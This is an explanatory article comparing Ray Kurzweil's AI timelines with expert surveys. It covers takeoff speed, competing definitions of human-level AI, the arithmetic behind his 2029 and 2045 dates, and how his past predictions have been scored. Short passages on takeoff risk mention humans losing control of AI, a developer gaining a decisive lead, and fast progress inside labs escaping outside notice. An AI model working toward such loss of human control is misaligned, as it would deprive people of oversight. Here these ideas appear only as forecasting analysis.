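# Could human-level and superhuman AI arrive suddenly? Kurzweil's timelines and expert forecasts compared

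## Two separate questions: when, and how suddenly

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) matches people across the range of mental work, and superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Forecasts of both are usually given as dates. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has long expected human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, while surveys of AI researchers have usually produced later dates. How suddenly AI will reach human level is a separate question from when. It could get there through a long series of slightly better systems, or one new system could be far better than everything before it. People often confuse the two questions, partly because "suddenly" has several meanings in everyday English.

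### Three meanings of "sudden"

Someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly may mean that it will come soon, improve very fast, or jump above its earlier trend.

The leap has the most exact definition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the work of a research group that studies the future of AI, counts a discontinuity when one advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead anyone to expect. The size of the leap is a number of years: how long progress at the old rate would have needed to cover the same ground. In computer chess, for instance, the record jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. (Somebody still has to decide how to draw the old trend, and AI Impacts does this by judgement. The group also leaves out measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand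 is infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, and nobody cares.)

A made-up example shows how much the three meanings differ. Suppose a single test measures AI, people score 100 on it, and a score of 1,000 is far beyond any human.

| History | How the score moves | Passes 100 in | Largest leap above trend | Time from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 80 in 2027, then up 8% every year | 2030 | none | 30 years |
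| Fast | 1 in 2053, doubling every year before and after | 2060 | none | 3 years |
| Leap | 50 in 2059, up 2% every year except 2060, when it goes to 100 | 2060 | 34 years | 117 years |

In the Soon history, human-level AI is three years away and nothing dramatic follows. In the Fast history, the score rises from 1 to 128 in seven years. That would feel explosive, but anyone who had plotted the doublings could have predicted the year decades ahead. In the Leap history, the trend pointed to a score of 51 for 2060, and at 2% growth a year, getting from 51 to 100 would take another 34 years. Nothing in the scores up to 2059 foreshadowed the leap, and afterwards AI returns to slow progress.

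Real histories can mix these. The usual candidate for a very fast rise is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. AI Impacts points out that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one to people living through it. An early date doesn't commit a forecaster to a leap either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, notes that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with some of the earliest dates, may be consistent with a gradual rise.

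### Before human level, and after it

Abrupt progress could come on the way to human-level AI, or afterwards, on the way to superintelligence. The later stretch, from roughly human level to far beyond it, is usually called the *takeoff*. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, treated the two possibilities as separate hypotheses and named each one.

Issawiki's page on *sudden emergence* describes it as a run of "mostly inconsequential systems" followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. *Explosive aftermath* is the claim that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence. According to Issawiki's page on explosive aftermath, readers often can't tell which of the two a writer means by "hard takeoff".

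In the table's Leap history, human-level AI emerges suddenly, but no explosive aftermath follows. The Fast history is nearly the reverse, with a smooth approach followed by a tenfold rise in three years. The two hypotheses also need different evidence. How often past technologies jumped bears mostly on sudden emergence, while how much AI can speed up AI research bears mostly on the aftermath. However, AI somewhat below human level may already speed up research, in which case progress would quicken well before AI reached human level, and that level would no longer look special.

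### From Good's machine to Bostrom's takeoffs

The argument that AI progress would become explosive once machines surpass people goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

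Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed a chain in which a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But Good's premises don't specify how long each step takes or how much better each machine is than the one that built it. If every generation takes ten years, or brings half the gain of the one before, there is a chain but no intelligence explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

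The use of "singularity" in this debate goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stan Ulam paraphrased it as saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the word to machines and made superhuman intelligence its central meaning. The essay combines all three meanings of "sudden". Vinge thought the event would come soon (he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030), would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution, and would likely have an unexpected trigger, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He gave calendar years so that people could check his claim, because AI enthusiasts had spent the previous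 thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Kurzweil adopted the word "singularity" but uses it to mean the point, around 2045, when humans who have merged with AI are vastly more intelligent than people are today. The forecast rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Kurzweil therefore expects rapid change soon, but the forecast depends entirely on this exponential trend continuing and doesn't require a sudden leap.

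Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI will literally do this. Modellers typically expect the curve to stop fitting reality before that date, and Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, dropped the word and sorted takeoffs by the clock in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

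rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system gets smarter is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort starts to come from the system itself, so every gain in intelligence increases optimisation power. Whether that produces an explosion depends on whether further improvements get harder as quickly as the effort grows. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

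Later writers kept Bostrom's terms but defined them differently. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades, so a two-year transition is "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme and "slow" in theirs. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. Many people who say they expect a "slow takeoff" therefore expect faster economic change than any in history.

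### What counts as human level

The target also has more than one definition. The longest-running surveys of AI researchers, organised by AI Impacts, use two. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

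The combined forecast from late 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two should be nearly the same event. The change of wording moved the answer by about seventy years, which is more than most of the disagreements between optimists and sceptics. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people picture physical work, or perhaps respondents estimated when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instruction.

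Even the abbreviation HLMI has more than one meaning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, defines HLMI in the same words. But in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), part of the sample answered a question about "human-level machine intelligence", also abbreviated HLMI. This arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, a much lower bar than doing every task.

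*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is looser still. Sarma and colleagues take it to mean systems that can do "most economically valuable work" as well as people or better, in many different fields, which is close to the definition in the charter of OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies. Other definitions in their collection turn on whether a system pursues goals by itself, or can automate nearly all of AI research, or does well on tests adapted from human psychometrics. (On one such battery GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, where 100% would be a well-educated adult.)

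A forecast without a definition can't be scored. If by 2035 machines do 95% of paid tasks better than the typical worker of 2019, but no robot can wire a house, a forecast of "human-level AI by 2035" will be right under the 90% definition and wrong under the one that Grace and colleagues used. If the forecaster never picked a definition, supporters will call the forecast correct, critics will call it false, and neither can show that the other is mistaken. A forecast also needs to specify a stage, because a capability can exist in a laboratory years before it reaches ordinary workplaces. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, both of whom may turn out to be right.

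Where AI stands in December 2026 also depends on the definition. The strongest models work as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That fits a trend that Sarma and colleagues report. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had even odds of finishing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. Such task lengths had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that pace five hours becomes about sixteen within a year. Ord describes how AI also helps to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, and leading companies talk of giving it more and more of the work of designing its own successor. Nobody has built HLMI, though, since that has to cover every task, including physical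 ones. Wiring a new house was among the tasks that the respondents of Grace and colleagues expected to take longest, and in late 2023 their combined forecast gave AI even odds of being able to do it within 17 years. People disagree in good faith about whether today's systems already do "most economically valuable work".

### Why the manner of arrival matters

The three imaginary histories differ in how much warning people get. In Soon, they get three years' notice of human-level AI, then decades to adapt before anything far beyond it arrives. In Fast, they get more than thirty years' notice if they believe the trend line, but then only three years to deal with everything. In Leap, they get no notice. Outsiders may get less warning than these curves suggest because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a rapid rise could happen inside AI laboratories before the public sees the systems.

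People's chance to correct mistakes depends mostly on how large each advance in AI is and how much time passes before the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a long-running dispute between two AI safety researchers, describes a hopeful case in which AI improves gradually, so people can test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and win government support before the stakes are highest. Ord worries that if AI speeds up its own development, each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, and people would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately capable systems. Fast progress could also cause trouble without a sudden leap or misbehaving AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress packed into a few years, in which people would have to make hard-to-reverse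 decisions in quick succession because of new weapons and new forms of political power.

One developer could pull decisively ahead through a large discontinuity or through fast enough continuous progress. AI Impacts suggests that this arguably requires a discontinuity, and the table shows why one might think so. A developer with a three-month lead is about 2% ahead of its rival in the Soon history and about 19% ahead in the Fast one, while the owner of the system that makes the Leap scores 100 against a rival's 51. But if the score doubled every month, a three-month lead would give a developer eight times its rival's score. This is why Ord thinks self-accelerating AI research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

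*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole more likely to end well, but not unambiguously safer, because AI would already have changed the economy and society a great deal before superhuman systems appeared. Many companies and governments would be competing by then, and nobody would be in a position to direct its development. People also get used to gradual change, so a sufficiently smooth rise in AI capabilities might never cause enough alarm at any one time for everyone to agree to act.

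## Working out what Kurzweil predicted and how he got his dates

Kurzweil has kept to the dates 2029 and 2045 for about twenty years. He still held to them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026). The events he predicts for those dates have changed more than the dates themselves.

### What happens in 2029 and in 2045

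Kurzweil traces the first date to 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later tied it to the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs the argument in his 2005 book, quotes him as expecting a machine to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, which would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

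His later wording is more demanding. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In October 2024, the interviewer Peter Diamandis asked whether human-level meant the level of a typical person. Kurzweil answered that AI would equal or beat any human at whatever that human can do, according to the transcripts collected as *Ray Kurzweil*. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, based on another interview, gives the same year for AGI but defines it as matching people across "a wide range of cognitive tasks", which is a much easier standard to meet.

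A machine could pass a Turing test in 2029 and still be unable to do everything that any human can. (It would have to hide some of its talents, though, since a candidate who multiplies twenty-digit numbers instantly gives the game away.)

Kurzweil has also changed how large he says the Singularity will be. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, he said a millionfold. If both numbers measure the same thing, the predicted increase is now a thousand times smaller, though the date is the same. He told BBC Science Focus that 2045 is when "we no longer have control of AI", which is hard to reconcile with the merger, since in most of his accounts the AI will be part of us.

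### The law of accelerating returns

In the Edge interview *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil explains that he started plotting trends to find out when the technology he needed would be ready. He says most inventors fail because they bring out a product at the wrong time.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the general theory, which covers all technology and biological evolution. According to the theory, each generation helps create the next. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself increases. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another then replaces it. Kurzweil counts five methods of computing so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled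 every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

The essay includes a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. Then

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

Better knowledge gives better computers, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to how much computing people buy. If N is constant, W grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂N. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is what Kurzweil calls a double exponential. (The last formula in his derivation isn't one, because its exponent simplifies to a multiple of t². But his equations do lead to a double exponential, and so does the curve that he fits to the data.)

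Much depends on c₂ staying constant, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much is already known. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance never rises. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth slows, and we can't tell from the fit to past data whether that will happen later.

Critics often object that exponential growth always hits a limit, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil agrees that each individual method of computing does. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, and he calculates that the laws of physics allow computers trillions of times more powerful than all human brains combined. This addresses the ultimate limit but doesn't guarantee that the next method will be ready on time.

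### From one brain to 2029

To turn the trend into a date, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he mainly estimates this by taking the computing engineers needed to imitate a small brain region and scaling it up to the whole brain.

One estimate of the brain's computing power comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times per second, and imitating each detection takes roughly 100 computer instructions, for a total of a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, so scaling up gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. An estimate based on software that locates sounds as well as people do is similar, and one based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum is 10¹⁵. Kurzweil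 rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. He estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹, but thinks that much might be needed only to copy a particular person's mind.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share the assumption that brain tissue does about as much useful computing per gram everywhere, whether in the retina or in the areas people use for planning.

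A personal computer in 2005 could do a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He then moved the date up to around 2020, because specialised chips could do repetitive work up to a thousand times more cheaply and because most of the computing power on the internet was idle. He expected software that could do what the brain does to take "about a decade longer", which put it at the end of the 2020s.

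So the 2029 date is a hardware date plus ten years, and the ten years don't come from any calculation. AI Impacts similarly complains that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress.

### From all brains to 2045

The second date compares all the machines that the world makes in a year with all the people in it:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
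2. The world by then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each also make 10²⁶. New machines now match humanity every year.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. A year's new machines add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil didn't think that step 3 would change human life profoundly enough to be the Singularity, so he chose step 4. AI Impacts can't see why. A billion may be a reasonable upper limit for when something drastic must have happened, but matching the whole of humanity every year sounds fairly drastic already. Had Kurzweil picked a factor of a million, his own growth rates would have put the Singularity in the late 2030s. (AI Impacts also points out that he compares a year's production of machines with the total stock of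 brains. That matters little if computers last only a few years.)

Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 also means doubling every five months, which is oddly fast compared with what the rest of the book assumes. Kurzweil does say that specialised chips and borrowed idle machines would probably raise the 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰, and doubling every eight months would then be enough to reach 10²⁶ by 2045. The 2045 date seems to depend on that increase. Elsewhere in the book he expects $1,000 of computing to overtake all human brains by 2050, and in the 2001 essay the year was 2049.

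### How far the dates move

Kurzweil maintains that the dates hardly depend on the brain estimate, and that if it is a thousand times too low, the Singularity comes only about eight years later. A simplified version of his calculation can test this claim. In this version, $1,000 bought 10⁹ calculations per second in 2005, the doubling time never changes, and spending and population are as in the steps above.

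| Doubling time | $1,000 buys a brain of 10¹⁴ | of 10¹⁶ | of 10¹⁹ | New machines reach a billion times humanity (10¹⁶ per brain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 months | 2019 | 2025 | 2034 | 2054 |
| 12 months | 2022 | 2028 | 2038 | 2061 |
| 16 months | 2027 | 2036 | 2049 | 2080 |
| 24 months | 2038 | 2052 | 2071 | 2118 |

The first row uses the doubling time implied by Kurzweil's projection for 2025. Its date is 2054, but adding the thousandfold gain from specialised chips and idle machines moves that to 2045, so the simplified version reproduces his result.

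The third row is closer to what happened. *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. The curve in his 2001 essay implied growth of about 220,000 times over the same period. Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but by his own figures hardware has fallen about four doublings behind the 2001 curve.

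At 16 months per doubling, the last column gives 2080. We can't simply move that date earlier to account for the thousandfold gain from specialised chips, because the 2024 figure uses the best prices any machine achieved, and those already reflect some specialised chips. Starting from 10¹⁰ instead of 10⁹ in 2005, or spending ten times as much, would make every date in the row about four years earlier.

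So Kurzweil is right that the brain estimate matters less than people might expect, but only if computing improves as fast as he assumed. With a doubling time of 16 months, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by thirteen years instead of eight. An error in the doubling time affects the later date much more than the earlier one, because it has longer to build up.

The slower trend weakens the case for 2045 far more than the case for 2029, because the first human-level AI doesn't have to be built for $1,000. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and a company willing to spend billions can run a brain's worth of computing long before a household can. The 2029 date depends on whether the software is good enough.

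### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. This bet is the most precise version of his forecast. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the rules, which are stricter than those of most Turing tests.

Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Candidates may invent a life story. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation, and no participant may have enhanced their intelligence with machines. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on the committee that chooses the judges and settles the details, along with a third member who takes the middle ground.

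To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, going by each candidate's median rank.

The second condition makes sense because there are only three judges. A machine with a 30% chance of fooling each judge would fool two or more of them about one time in five. It would get at least three trials per session, and the rules don't specify how many it has to pass.

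Published tests have been much shorter. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. That is encouraging for Kurzweil's second condition. But five minutes of small talk reveals little about how a machine would do in the bet, where a judge has two hours and can return after an hour to something the candidate said at the start, or teach it a game and see how it learns.

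Kurzweil hasn't been quick to claim that he has won his Turing test bet. After the organisers of a 2014 event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, he published a transcript of his own conversation with it to show how poorly it performed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. By October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

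### Sixteen years without a jump

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth stays finite however steep it becomes. He says it only looks like a break to people used to slower change. His example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers over two years in the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and its growth seemed sudden, though it had quadrupled both times.

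The same applies to the period after 2029. A millionfold rise over sixteen years is twenty doublings, or about one every ten months. This resembles the Fast history described earlier.

Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI matches people in 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil replied that machines will surpass people in the 2030s, and that this will be remarkable, but that by "Singularity" he means people merging with AI. He expects that to require tiny robots in the brain, far more capable than today's implants. His example of today's implants was Neuralink's device, which two paralysed patients had received and could use to control a computer. His 2045 date is therefore partly a forecast about medicine. Diamandis also asked whether self-improving AI would lead to a hard takeoff, and Kurzweil answered "No, but it's going to be exponential". In a statement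 for Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he again used the language of exponential growth, describing AI as a way for humans to expand who they are, but gave no dates.

It isn't obvious that the curve should be so smooth. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, and suggests that one year of their work would be like a millennium. If anything like them exists in the 2030s, his date of 2045 looks late. He could answer that computers have always helped to design computers, so the trend already includes this feedback. But people did most of the thinking throughout the period he plotted, and his equations stay the same once machines take over most of it. Someone who accepts his premises about machine intelligence therefore has some reason to expect a faster rise than he does.

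### Whether software keeps up with hardware

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave the best-known reply to Kurzweil in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are only three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers were only beginning to understand it.

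Kurzweil never claimed that hardware was enough, and in 2005 he called it "necessary but not sufficient". He had two arguments that brain science would deliver the rest. The first is that brain science also grows exponentially, since the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. He compares this to the human genome project, which critics expected to take thousands of years and which finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. However, a genome has a known number of letters, so anyone could work out how much remained to be done. There is no similar measure of progress in understanding the brain, and doubling the scanning data may add much less than double the insight.

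His other argument is that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The genome contains at most about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, which Kurzweil says is less than Microsoft Word, and only about half of that describes the brain. The cerebellum, which has more than half of the brain's neurons, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. This is a good reason to think engineers wouldn't have to specify every connection by hand. But a short program can be extremely hard to find, and Kurzweil himself estimates that learning from the world makes the brain about a billion times more complex than its genetic plan.

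Slow brain science is no longer much of an argument against 2029, because the language models that Kurzweil cites in 2024 as signs of progress learned mostly from enormous amounts of text, and their builders didn't need a detailed account of the brain. He had partly foreseen this. Copying the brain was his favourite route in 2001, but he also expected computers to read all the world's literature once they could understand it. Slow brain science remains a serious argument against 2045, because nobody can add layers of artificial neurons to a living brain without understanding a good deal about how it works.

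### Whether cheap computing changes everything else

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and thought the review topical enough to republish in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. He complains that Kurzweil mistakes computing for technology as a whole. Anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes, but the copy the publisher posted to Quiggin from America took six weeks to arrive, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. Quiggin also notes that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and argues that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill.

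Quiggin reposted the review in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), with a new introduction that applies its economics to the current AI boom. Everything turns on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is roughly the percentage by which people use more of it when the price falls by 1%. Call it ε. If computing becomes k times cheaper, total spending on it changes by a factor of

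k^(ε − 1)

When ε is exactly 1, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing leads people to use a thousand times as much, so they spend the same as before. Quiggin thinks ε has been close to 1 for decades, since information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. Small differences from 1 matter over a long enough period. If ε is 1.1, a millionfold fall in price makes spending four times as large, and if ε is 0.9, spending shrinks to a quarter.

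In his calculation for 2045, Kurzweil counts only computations per second. A billionfold rise in those need not bring people anything close to a billionfold rise in benefits, and if demand behaves as it has in the past, computing could become almost free without taking over the economy. Quiggin allows that superintelligent agents would change this and let AI take over. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, though he adds that "no one can tell for sure".

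In the Barcelona talk, Kurzweil answers that other industries will become information technologies. Music went from records to data files, and he expects housing and clothing to follow as AI extends the falling price of computing to everything people buy. Music could make this change because a song is only information, but a house also requires land, timber, and people or machines to build it.

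## Scoring Kurzweil's past predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked, but assessments differ widely. Kurzweil rated his predictions for 2009 as 94% correct and later as 86% correct, while a group of volunteers rated them as 42% correct. A stricter assessor, using a different list of his predictions, arrived at 7%.

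### Turning a book into a list

Kurzweil writes in paragraphs, so a scorer first has to divide the text into statements, and the score depends on how they divide it. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, one volunteer said they marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true. Kurzweil gets 50% on that passage if it counts as two predictions and 0% if it counts as one. Dividing the text more finely can also lower his score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, one mistake is counted four times.

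Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. In a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, he told volunteers to judge them against conditions in the United States and to count any that had come true by 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a ten-year format. Obvious predictions earned full marks. Volunteers were to read vague words like "many" and "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. They were also to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. This test excludes prophecies that make sense only afterwards. "Two mighty towers will fall" seems to foretell the attacks of September 2001, but a reader in 1999 might equally have expected two institutions to decline.

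Each volunteer rated the predictions as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Without the middle option, scorers would have to label predictions that were too vague to judge as hits or misses arbitrarily. The volunteers worked through the predictions in random order so they couldn't pick the ones they found easy or annoying. One scorer isn't enough, however careful. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that panellists who scored another set of old forecasts differed greatly over how many had come true.

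Forecasters can prevent much of this trouble. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, labels his predictions "by" or "no earlier than" a given date and scores them publicly as the dates arrive.

### The scores side by side

Kurzweil sent a critic his first tally in January 2010, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. The full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), followed in October. His categories don't quite match Armstrong's, so the table groups the closest ones.

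| Who scored | Predictions for | Statements | True | Roughly true | Undecided or partly true | Mostly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 82% | 12% | 3% | 2% ("10 years off") | 1% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 78% | 8% | 12% | none | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 27% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% with the next column | | 13% | 16% | 41% |
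| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | just over 50% |

Kurzweil scored his predictions from the same book twice, counting 108 statements in one tally and 147 in the other. The larger tally has 26 more correct statements and 14 more partly correct ones, but the number he called wrong or ten years off is three in both.

The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, or about three per statement. One person made 172 of them, but averaging by person instead of by judgement changes the percentages by only about a point. Volunteers at Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good deeds, judged the predictions more harshly. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the Youtopia result less weight because those volunteers chose which statements to score and did not work blind.

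The scores for 2019 rest on much more data. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong collected 3,078 judgements, about 29 per statement. He published the distribution as a chart, and the percentages in the table are one reader's figures for it. Kurzweil's share of true and weakly true judgements fell from 42% for 2009 to about 24% for 2019. Part of the fall may come from stricter dating, since the volunteers didn't give him the two extra years he had been allowed for 2009, but two more years probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

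The 7% comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who checked a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis had cited as evidence for Kurzweil's 86%. Luu grades strictly, and the highest score among the well-known futurists he could score was 10%, so his 7% isn't comparable with Armstrong's figure.

There is no set standard for how high these percentages should be. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the claim that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers. Armstrong also strongly suspects that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse. To test that, we would need to know how other people judged the same statements in 1999.

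Some of Kurzweil's most famous successes were also less original than they look. In 1990, when only about two million people had internet access, he predicted that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and databases. But IEEE Spectrum points out that France had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

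### Three predictions for 2019

The volunteers rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of a statement's ratings measures how much the volunteers disagreed. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if half say true and half say false. Across the 105 statements, it averaged 0.97.

One of Kurzweil's best-scoring predictions, with an average of 1.4, was about privacy. He expected people to protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, but privacy to remain a major political issue, with practically every move a person made stored in a database somewhere. Those are at least three claims, and all of them hold up well. The vagueness helps a little, since "somewhere" is easy to satisfy, but a reader in 1999 could have learned something from the prediction. That is less clear for the only prediction that scored better, that the human underclass would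 still be an issue.

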